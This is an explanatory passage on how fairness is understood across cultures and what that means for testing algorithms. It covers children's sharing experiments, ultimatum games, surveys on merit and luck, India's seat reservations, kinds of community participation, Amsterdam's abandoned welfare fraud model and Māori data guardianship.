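Sambasivan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that refusing an advantage is more prevalent in the West. The results from Uganda fit this pattern less well. Blake and colleagues note that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which might explain the result, but they say only tests in other Ugandan communities could show whether it does.

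The game also doesn't measure beliefs about fairness directly. A child who rejects an offer of four treats to the other child's one takes away the other child's only treat, so a child in Senegal might accept it out of kindness while thinking it unfair. Children who reject the smaller share may simply dislike getting less than a rival, as Blake and colleagues acknowledge.

*Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) examined how children divide rewards for work. The 155 participants, aged 4 to 11, came from a German suburb and from communities of Haiǁom foragers in Namibia and Samburu herders in Kenya. Pairs of children fished for magnetic cubes in a game rigged so that one child caught nine and the other three. Each pair then received 12 sweets, one for each cube, and divided them with no adult in the room.

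| | Pairs | Pairs in which the child with nine cubes got more than half | Median number of sweets for that child |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27 | 63% | 9 |
| Haiǁom | 22 | 68% | 7 |
| Samburu | 26 | 46% | 5.5 |

The German and Haiǁom children both gave more sweets to the more productive child, but the Germans typically matched sweets to cubes, while the Haiǁom stayed close to an equal split. The two groups seem to share a concept of fairness but hold different conceptions of it.

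The Samburu result is harder to interpret. The Samburu children's divisions were often very unequal but followed no clear principle, and even when both children had caught six cubes, only 6 of 27 pairs split the sweets evenly. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that these children have little practice dividing things, because Samburu elders decide how to distribute most of them. If so, the experiment is weak evidence of what Samburu people consider fair. Schäfer and colleagues expect some universals, because they find it hard to imagine a culture that rewards laziness over hard work.

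Schooling may explain some of the differences that appear to be cultural. In *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks*, Jara-Ettinger, Kidd and colleagues (2015) found that children stopped sharing equally in merit-based tasks when they learned to count. Only about half of the Haiǁom participants were enrolled in school.

A third experiment came closer to asking children what they thought was right. In *Taking turns or not?*, Zeidler, Herrmann and colleagues (2016) gave 168 pairs of children a task in which they could share the rewards equally only by taking turns. Almost all the German pairs took turns from the start, while among the Samburu and Kikuyu of Kenya one child usually took everything in the first round. The Jacobs Foundation describes a follow-up in which children judged how others had played. Most Kenyan children said that the child who took all the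 rewards had played as one should, while the German children all preferred taking turns. But children who saw the task as a contest may have been describing how to win it rather than what was fair.

### Bargaining for a day's wages

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, studied adults in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In their main experiment, 564 pairs played the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, worth about a day's local wages or more. The other player can accept or refuse the offer, and if they refuse, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any amount above zero, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

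Proposers did not commonly do that in any society. But average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Quichua and the Machiguenga, two peoples of the South American rainforest, to 57% in the Indonesian village of Lamalera. Hadza responders, who are foragers in Tanzania, refused 9 of the 21 offers of a fifth or less. Tsimane responders in Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, although nearly half were for 30% or less.

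Two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Au and the Gnau, refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. Henrich and colleagues connect this with local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift creates a debt. The players may have been avoiding an obligation, which an outsider who saw only the refusals could mistake for a rejection of generosity.

In earlier experiments, students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta had made much the same offers, so the variation does not divide the West from everyone else. In the 15 small societies, people offered more where they traded more in markets and where their livelihood depended more on cooperation. Offers also varied among the Hadza, averaging 40% in a large camp and 27% in small ones. Some samples were tiny, such as the ten pairs of Kazakh herders.

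An offer in the ultimatum game reflects fear of refusal as well as a sense of fairness. Henrich and colleagues therefore estimated which offer would have earned proposers the most money in each group where responders had refused at least one offer. The average offer was higher than this estimate in every one of these groups, though aversion to risk could explain some of the difference.

### Luck and merit in 60 countries

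In a much larger experiment, participants settled other people's claims, which is closer to what a fairness test does. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Two workers did a job, and one received six dollars while the other received nothing. The participant could leave this alone or redistribute the money. Some participants learned that luck had decided who was paid, and others that the better performer had won (Science Norway, *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*). For a third group, redistributing the money meant losing part of it.

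Participants across the world cared much more about the source of inequality than about the cost of reducing it. They accepted more inequality when the winner had performed better, which is good evidence of a widely shared belief that performance can justify a larger reward.

People in different countries disagreed mostly about whether inequality from luck is acceptable. *Meritocrats* accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck, *egalitarians* dislike both, and *libertarians* accept both. The meritocratic view was most common in the West, though the other two had substantial support in many countries. Norwegian participants left the least inequality and Chinese participants the most. Libertarian choices were most common in China and India. An evaluator who assumes that people in a "collectivist" society prefer equal shares could therefore be badly wrong.

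Some of the disagreement may come from different beliefs about luck rather than about fairness. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck, because everything that happens has a meaning. A participant who thinks so may leave the money with the winner, believing the winner was meant to have it.

### Differences within countries

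National averages can hide differences within a country. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) found that people in richer countries are more meritocratic, and so are richer people within each country. A tester who adopted "national values" might therefore adopt the values of the better-off.

Bechert and Osberg (2026), in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, measured how much of the disagreement lies between countries. They used a 2019 survey in which 51,582 people in 34 countries stated what workers in different jobs should earn. On average across countries, the median respondent wanted the head of a large national company to earn about five times as much as an unskilled factory worker. Bechert and Osberg then divided the variation in this ratio into two parts:

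total variation = variation between country averages + variation within countries

Only 4.9% of the variation in opinions about pay gaps was between countries, and the rest was within them. If the same split held for two equally large countries where opinions followed bell curves of the same width, a random person from the less egalitarian country would favour a wider pay gap than a random person from the other about 63% of the time. With no difference between the countries, it would be 50%.

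Opinions about pay do not follow a bell curve. The least egalitarian fifth of respondents accounted for 86% of the variation within countries, because some of them accepted enormous pay gaps. These extreme answers affect both parts of the calculation, so 4.9% is a poor measure of how much typical respondents differ. Bechert and Osberg find that most people in every country favour fairly similar, modest gaps. A question about luck or past injustice might divide countries more.

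Similar values do not guarantee similar views about AI either. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries or territories, who judged whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They sorted respondents into 11 profiles based on their other values. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the profiles. With a range that narrow, a person's profile would explain less than 2% of the variation in individual answers. However, the question measured support for AI, not what people think a fair system would do.

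### Which metric people choose

Few surveys have asked people in several countries about fairness metrics. The largest, *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States. Participants chose the most suitable of four metrics for each of three scenarios, which involved hiring staff, giving awards for student art and giving awards to employees. One metric was *quantitative parity*, which requires the same number of successes from each group however many people applied. If 900 men and 100 women applied for 20 jobs, ten men and ten women would be hired, so a woman would be nine times as likely as a man to succeed.

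| | Understood enough to be counted, out of 1,000 | Most popular metric |
|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | Equalised odds |
| France | 241 | Quantitative parity |
| Japan | 496 | Equal opportunity |
| United States | 284 | Equal opportunity |

A participant's country influenced their choice of fairness metric more than gender, religion or any other recorded trait. Americans favoured the same metric as the Japanese but a different one from the French, so the choices did not split along Western and non-Western lines. Participants in all four countries also tended to accept most of the metrics as suitable, so looking only at their first choices exaggerates the disagreement.

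A more serious problem is that Sasaki and colleagues excluded everyone who answered fewer than four of eight comprehension questions correctly, which left only 1,533 of the 4,000 participants. The French result therefore represents the 24% of French participants who passed, and they may differ from other French people in education or patience. The survey can't establish which metric the French public would choose if everyone understood the options.

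Preferences also vary within a country, depending on the decision being made. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American experiment in which demographic parity best matched people's sense of fairness in predicting crime and skin cancer. Sasaki and colleagues summarise American interviews in which equalised odds was the slight favourite for assessing the risk of child abuse. The first study had 100 participants and the second had 12, so neither could establish how Americans in general view fairness.

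People who disagree about a system may share a principle and differ about the facts. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants of all political leanings and identities approved of algorithms that ignored demographic groups and condemned ones that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as the neutral algorithm, while conservatives thought them as unfair as the ones that favoured privileged groups. In bail decisions, the split was between racial minorities and the dominant racial group.

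Lima and colleagues trace much of this to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions were unjust did not change their opinions of the algorithms. An evaluator who wants to know why two communities prefer different criteria should therefore ask about their beliefs about history as well as their values.

People may also care about things that no group metric measures. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) surveyed people in Bangladesh, mostly university students. The respondents worried about bias, but they also stressed users' control over systems and the accountability of those who run them.

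### What other conceptions would have a tester measure

Several thinkers, including Rawls, have developed conceptions of justice that don't start by comparing error rates. Rawls's *difference principle* allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off. He meant it for a society's main institutions, not for a single lender, but a tester inspired by it would look at how well the worst-off group does as well as the gap between groups. Rejecting more people in group A to bring its approval rate closer to group B's lower rate would achieve nothing by that standard.

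B. R. Ambedkar, who later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, wrote *Annihilation of Caste* in 1936 as a speech for a group of Hindu reformers, who cancelled the event after seeing the text. He argued that caste divides workers as well as work, because it ranks them and assigns their occupations at birth. He wanted a society based on liberty, equality and fraternity, in which people mixed freely, and he saw marriage between castes as the real remedy for caste.

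A tester applying Ambedkar's standard would compare castes at every step of the hierarchy, not only Dalits with everyone else, and check whether a system keeps people in inherited work. Suppose a recruitment app recommends cleaning jobs to 60% of Dalits with a secondary education and 10% of Brahmins with the same education. If it perfectly predicts who will accept such jobs, it satisfies equalised odds. It would still fail Ambedkar's standard because it helps preserve the caste order he wanted to abolish.

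**Ubuntu and relational ethics.** *Ubuntu* is a southern African tradition often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi contrasts it with a Western tradition that defined a person by individual rationality. If relationships help to make us who we are, a system can wrong someone by damaging their relationships. For example, a lending app might treat men and women identically but still set families against one another by messaging a late borrower's relatives and workmates to shame the borrower into paying. A tester could ask borrowers and their contacts about quarrels, lost friendships and withdrawn help, and compare their answers with those of similar people who had not used the app.

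In *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021), Birhane asks researchers to start with the people a system harms most, to understand why a pattern exists before predicting from it, and to accept that ideas of fairness change. A lender that followed this advice would find out why so many women have no credit records before using that pattern to make predictions. When testing its model, it would interview the people worst affected first, and it would repeat the test as conditions changed, because a model that passed in 2021 might not pass in 2026.

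Under a restorative approach to justice, what happens after a mistake matters as much as how often mistakes occur. A false negative rate gives the same weight to an error that officials correct within a week and to the one that left Bismillah Bee's family without subsidised food for more than seven years. A restorative test could record how many wronged people the agency found, how long each waited, what they got back, and whether they considered the matter settled.

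Sen criticises Rawls for seeking perfectly just institutions when people usually need to know which of the available options is less unjust. He would compare the lender's system with realistic alternatives, such as a loan officer or a village savings group. He also argues that people need different amounts of the same resource to achieve the same thing. A trader who cannot walk may have to pay for transport, so a loan that lets another trader open a stall may not be enough for her. A tester could therefore count how many people in each group got a loan and how many of them managed to open and keep a stall.

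### One hundred seats

Reservations, a system of quotas, are India's best-known way of expressing a local idea of justice in numbers. Nearly all the experts Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed discussed them as a technique for algorithmic fairness. India designed them for Dalits and Adivasis and later extended them to groups including other backward castes, women and disabled people. The quotas can cover 30% to 80% of places, depending on the policy.

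The usual rule for caste quotas in India often gives a different result from demographic parity. A university ranks all applicants and first fills its open seats from the top of the list, whatever the applicants' caste. It then gives the reserved seats to the highest-ranked remaining members of the reserved group. In the *Indra Sawhney* case of 1992, India's Supreme Court said that people from a reserved group who win open seats on merit do not count against the group's quota. The economists Tayfun Sönmez and Bumin Yenmez, who analysed these rules in *Econometrica* in 2022, describe the reserved places as "over and above" the open ones.

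Suppose a university has 1,000 applicants for 100 seats. It reserves 25 of the seats for a group that makes up 250 of the applicants, and six members of that group win open seats.

| | Reserved group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 250 | 750 |
| Open seats won | 6 | 69 |
| Reserved seats | 25 | 0 |
| Total seats | 31 | 69 |
| Share of applicants admitted | 12.4% | 9.2% |

Demographic parity would give the reserved group 25 seats, so both groups would have a 10% admission rate. Here the ratio of the two rates is 0.74, so a tester applying the four-fifths threshold would report that the university disadvantages everyone outside the reserved group. The ratio also falls as the reserved group wins more seats in open competition. If the group won four open seats, the ratio would be 0.82 and pass the test, but with five it would be 0.78 and fail.

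The verdict reverses when only the open seats are counted, because the reserved group makes up 25% of the applicants but wins 8% of those seats. People who think the entrance exam measures ability fairly may see 31 seats as too many, while those who think the scores reflect generations of exclusion from good schools may see them as partial repair. That dispute concerns both history and what society owes people because of it, so it can't be settled with these numbers.

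India's quotas for women and for disabled people generally set a minimum instead, so seats that members win on merit count towards it. If the 250 applicants above were women with a minimum of 25 seats, the six who won seats on merit would count, and the university would have to add only 19 more to reach 25. Demographic parity would then hold exactly.

So a tester in India has to establish which rule applies, then check whether the software follows it. If a program wrongly counted the six open seats against a caste quota, it would deprive the reserved group of six places it was legally entitled to, but would still get a perfect score on a test for demographic parity.

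### Ideas that are hard to turn into tests

An idea can't serve as an evaluation criterion if nobody can say what would violate it. Unlike reservations, Ubuntu doesn't come with a formula, so two testers could apply it to the same lender and reach opposite conclusions, and a company could advertise any app as an expression of Ubuntu.

Defenders of Ubuntu as a basis for fairness can argue that it has consequences a tester can check, such as whether a lending app damages borrowers' relationships, and that the standard metrics depend on judgement too. But a survey of borrowers' quarrels would capture only a small part of Ubuntu, and an app could pass it while violating other parts. The survey would be more useful for finding particular harms than for certifying that an app satisfies the whole tradition.

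Other demands concern whether to use a system at all. Barcomb and colleagues want communities to be able to refuse automated decisions, and they point out that some people reject large AI models because of their environmental cost. Improving a model's scores on a fairness test would not address that objection. An evaluator could still check whether people had a real chance to refuse and what happened to those who did.

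Barcomb and colleagues also suggest tests that keep several conflicting answers instead of choosing one as correct. That could work for a chatbot explaining a disputed custom, but a bank has to approve or refuse each loan, so someone must decide which conception of fairness it will follow.

### When the local tradition is unjust

Caste hierarchy and Ambedkar's campaign against it are both local to India, so a tester told to "follow local values" still has to choose between them. Even opponents of untouchability disagreed. In his 1936 reply to Ambedkar's *Annihilation of Caste*, Gandhi defended an ideal in which people followed their ancestors' occupations but no occupation ranked above another. The recruitment app might be acceptable under that ideal if cleaners had the same pay and respect as priests, but it would still be unacceptable under Ambedkar's.

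The bare concept of justice doesn't settle the matter either. A defender of caste could accept that arbitrary distinctions are wrong but claim that birth into a low caste is a just result of conduct in an earlier life. A universalist or someone who holds the middle view needs a more substantial principle to reject the hierarchy.

Rawls's *original position* is an imagined situation in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. Nobody who might turn out to be a Dalit would have a good reason to choose untouchability. Here a device from American philosophy supports the conclusion of an Indian anti-caste leader, so it would be a mistake to assume by default that "Western" and "local" ideas conflict.

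Sen thinks the original position is too closed, because only members of the society take part and they may share a prejudice. He would also listen to outsiders, whose views might expose that prejudice. In a village where even many of the poor accept caste rules, an evaluator who consulted only villagers could miss the injustice. Outsiders would challenge local reasons, but they would not have the final say.

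A relativist could answer that Dalits form a community with its own standards, but the lender also serves their neighbours and can't follow two incompatible standards in one decision. Dalits may also disagree among themselves.

### What human rights rule out

Evaluators can use human rights as one way to limit appeals to local values. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids discrimination by birth as well as by race, sex or religion. In 2002 the UN committee that monitors the treaty against racial discrimination said that the treaty's ban on discrimination by descent covers caste, but India's government disputes this. Under the committee's reading, a lender may not refuse Dalits for being Dalits, even if every other customer approves.

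Critics have long objected that human rights are a Western idea. The American Anthropological Association raised this worry in 1947, while the UN was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But the people who worked on the text included Peng Chun Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India, who pressed for "all human beings" in place of "all men". Dalit organisations have since taken their own complaints to the UN. This doesn't prove that human rights are universal, but it makes them harder to dismiss as imposed by outsiders.

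Human rights still leave much undecided. The treaty against racial discrimination permits temporary special measures for disadvantaged groups, so a university could plausibly defend giving the group either 25 or 31 seats, but it would be much harder to defend giving it none.

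## Kinds of participation and how much power each gives

If a university could defend either 25 or 31 seats, someone must still choose between them, and most fairness tests involve choices like this. Critics who want affected people to help make these choices call this *participation*, which means involvement in decisions about a system and ranges from being asked for an opinion to holding a veto. Organisations use the word for many activities, some of which give people no influence.

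### What falls short of participation

Suppose a lender wants to know whether its system is fair to women who run market stalls. The lender could involve many of them without letting them decide anything.

A lender could put borrowers' repayment records in a dataset, perhaps without their knowledge. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues argue in *Power to the People?* (2022) that people participate only if they know they are doing so. They also distinguish participation from inclusion, since a person can belong to a group without ever voting, writing or acting in it.

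It could pay some of the women to label data. More than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images that helped launch modern image recognition. The collection depended on their work, but the work gave them no say in what the collection was for.

The lender could ask customers whether its app is easy to use. This is user research, and it becomes participation only if the answers can change a decision. It also misses the women the lender refused, because they never became customers. For *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who organise participation in machine learning projects. The organisers often found it harder to involve people affected by a system than people who use it. One said that projects were far from having patients help develop the diagnostic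 tools that doctors use on them.

Finally, the lender could ask someone else to speak for the women. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) found projects in which teachers stood in for children, trained actors for patients, and a technology company's staff for people of similar backgrounds. The women would have some power if they could choose and replace their representative, but none if the lender chose the representative, however well that person understood their lives.

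### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, published the best-known scale of participation in "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969). The scale has eight rungs, which the examples below apply to a lender's fairness test.

| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A borrowers' association runs the test and decides what happens next |
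| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Borrowers hold most seats on the board that sets the test, or can veto it |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | The lender and the borrowers must agree on the test |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few borrowers sit on an advisory board, but the lender decides |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The lender surveys borrowers and promises nothing |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The lender tells borrowers how it tests its system |
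| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | The lender offers refused applicants lessons in managing money and leaves its system alone |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | The lender puts friendly borrowers on a powerless committee and advertises their support |

The important boundary on Arnstein's ladder is between rungs 5 and 6. At rung 5 and below, people may speak and even persuade, but they can't make anyone act. Arnstein called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process", because the powerful can claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit.

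Arnstein knew that the ladder was a simplification. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and real programmes don't divide neatly into eight types. A project can also be on several rungs at once. For example, borrowers might choose the metric but have no influence over interest rates. A higher rung isn't always better for the people on it. Running a fairness test takes time that a stallholder may not have, and she might prefer a competent regulator to do it. Delgado and colleagues use a shorter scale, from consulting people to letting them own the project, and say that ownership need not be the goal of every project.

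### Work, consultation and justice

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides participation by the relationship between participants and the people who build the system.

*Participation as work* covers the labour that machine learning depends on, such as labelling pictures, moderating content, or proving one is human by picking out photographs on a website. Much of it is unpaid, and people often do it without noticing. Most of it isn't participation by the definition above, but Sloane and colleagues include it partly to make it visible. They want companies to ask for consent, offer a way to opt out, and pay.

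*Participation as consultation* consists of short, separate exercises such as a workshop or an online call for ideas. Sloane and colleagues warn that these can become just for show, especially when a city requires a workshop before issuing a permit and planners then ignore what people say.

*Participation as justice* is a long-term partnership in which both sides benefit and people who usually have little power help direct the work. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can do this well. A company makes money by selling one product in many places at little extra cost, while a partnership needs staff, time and trust in each new place.

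The three categories don't directly measure how much power participants have. A company can keep every decision to itself throughout a ten-year partnership, and participants with a veto can end a project in a single meeting.

Sloane and colleagues use the term *participation-washing* for the risk that token or exploitative involvement will make a system look legitimate. The lender would be participation-washing if it held one workshop with stallholders, changed nothing and then advertised an app "designed with women traders". Consultation that changes little is not participation-washing if the lender says how little it changed.

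### What participants get to decide

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that described participatory work on AI systems and interviewed 12 of the researchers. In all 80 projects, participants helped shape the user interface, such as how a system explains its results, but they had much less influence over anything else.

| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the interface | 80 |
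| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

A fairness criterion involves objectives and thresholds, so it belongs largely in the third row. Nine in ten of these projects gave participants no say at that level.

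The zero in the last row is partly a result of how the researchers chose the papers. If a community had persuaded a team to abandon AI at the first meeting, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system. The interviews still support the finding. The researchers interviewed said they could often discuss how an organisation would use AI but not whether it would, because managers, funders or legislation had already settled that. One said participation often amounted to two hours, and thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token exercise can use up people's time and take the place of a more serious one.

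In some projects, participants compared pairs of options, and a model trained on their answers then "voted" in their place in later decisions. This allows thousands of decisions without a meeting for each, but the model preserves the opinions participants held at one moment. In a project on allocating resources, the researcher compared modelling participants' values to "trying to hit a moving target". Participants who began by favouring their own neighbourhoods came to care about poverty elsewhere as they worked through the comparisons.

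A newer survey, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), seems much more encouraging. Of the 131 projects it catalogued, communities led 39, and only 6 were public consultations. People took part in defining the problem in 85 projects and in governance in 72, but in training a model in only 16.

The two surveys don't show that participation improved between 2023 and 2026. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for affected people, their representatives or front-line workers to influence decisions, so many of the weak projects in the earlier survey would not have qualified. Mushkani's catalogue shows that stronger forms of participation exist, but not how common they are. It relies on public documents, which project teams often wrote, and Mushkani searched mainly in English and German. The United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the projects.

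### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud check

A case in Amsterdam shows that public documents can leave out the most important thing about a consultation. The city tried to build a fair system for checking welfare applications and asked welfare recipients what they thought of it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave them the model and ran their tests on its confidential records. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures.

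The Netherlands had good reason to be careful about algorithms. Its national government had used one to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations.

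Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect.

The city then had to choose a fairness metric. It settled on the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The first version of the model gave these results:

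| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city rejected the last measure because it thought this measure reflected the model's efficiency more than the burden on vulnerable groups.

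The city's own metric has a weakness too. If p is the share of a group whose applications really need investigating, then

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

The figures in the table imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Even if the model had satisfied the city's metric exactly, among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants would have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants. Those values of p also depend on past investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were subjective.

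The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients, advocates and others who represented recipients' interests. Officials presented the plan to it in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. After hearing its views, they reduced the number of variables and dropped some that could introduce bias, including age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also called the algorithm disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

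The city went ahead and tried the model on recent applications in May 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Human caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the team *reweighted* its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in the city's metric almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

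In mid-2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. Staff had marked more than half of the cases in the training data as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part in a pilot this small. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, a model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

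Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to screening applications by the old method, which the city's own analysis had found biased.

### A say over the metric and a say over the system

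The Participation Council influenced which variables the model used, but officials chose the metric and decided to continue after the council objected. Even the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

The Participation Council's main objection was that it thought the city should not experiment on people in this way at all, and more influence over the metric would not have met that objection. The metric compares groups, so the city could satisfy it by wrongly investigating 2% of every group, or 40%. The council could have expressed part of its view as a limit on how many innocent people the city investigates for each fraud it finds, but proposing one would still have meant accepting that the system should exist.

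There is a reasonable case against giving such a council a veto. It would have let fifteen people overrule a city government that voters can remove, and a veto in 2022 would have left the biased caseworkers in charge. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members were so afraid of another scandal.

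Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, says its members had also always called the caseworkers' existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, suggested an algorithm that would find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A group that can only accept or reject a fraud detector can't propose such an alternative, so the power to set the agenda matters as well as the power to veto.

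The pilot confirmed the council's fear that the system would discriminate, but the council also objected in principle to judging applicants by comparing them with other people, which even a perfectly balanced model would have done. Amnesty International takes a similar view and called in June 2026 for a ban on governments' use of algorithms for risk profiling, as van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International*.

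The city's later accounts of the consultation omit that the council asked it to stop the project. *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, on Open Research Amsterdam, a website where the city shares research, lists Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and says the council gave "valuable input". Officials did change the model after listening to the council, but a reader of that page would think the council had supported the project. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks the system as out of use but still lists equal treatment among its advantages.

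In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. The formal decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), says an evaluation had found that the arrangement did not work properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

### Co-option

Birhane and colleagues warn of *co-option*, in which an institution uses people's participation for its own ends. Their oldest example is British rule in Africa in the 1920s. Officials governed through local chiefs, which made colonial orders look like the decisions of local authorities.

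Co-option can also happen after a project that its participants controlled. More than 400 people from over 20 countries worked through Masakhane, a grassroots research community, to improve machine translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and produced tests for translating English into 39 African languages. But companies with far more computing power can use such openly shared work to build products, and speakers of those languages may gain little from them.

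Birhane and colleagues also argue that participation cannot replace democratic government. In a democracy, citizens have a right to hold decision-makers to account, whereas a company chooses whom to invite to its workshop and can stop inviting them. The worst-off people often cannot attend because they lack the time, literacy or contacts. The word "community" can also hide the power that some members have over others. For example, a lender could accurately say it had consulted a village after speaking only to the heads of dominant-caste families.

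### Indigenous control of data

Some Indigenous groups have kept control of their data by refusing to share it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, organised a drive in 2018 to collect speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Birhane and colleagues report that Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days. That was enough to build tools such as speech recognition.

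Researchers commonly publish such recordings for anyone to use. The Māori speakers refused, because companies with no connection to the language could then have shaped its future. They insisted that Māori people should build any technology based on the recordings and benefit most from it. Te Hiku Media shares data only under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which makes the holder a caretaker of the data, not its owner.

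The *CARE principles*, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, state similar ideas in general form:

- *Collective benefit*: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data
- *Authority to control*: they should govern how others collect and use it
- *Responsibility*: those who use the data should show how they support Indigenous peoples' self-determination
- *Ethics*: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage

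This arrangement is at the top of Arnstein's ladder because it gives the community authority to control the data. A community that holds the recordings can decide which speakers a speech recogniser must understand, such as elders or speakers of a regional dialect, and withhold the data from a developer who won't test it with those speakers. It can also decide that nobody should build the system.

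Controlling data gives a community power only if others want the data and can't easily get it elsewhere. A company may be able to gather enough speech from broadcasts or websites without asking the community. Amsterdam's welfare applicants had much less power, because they had to hand over their information to get money to live on. Even when a community controls its data, its members may disagree about who should speak for them.

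### What the law requires

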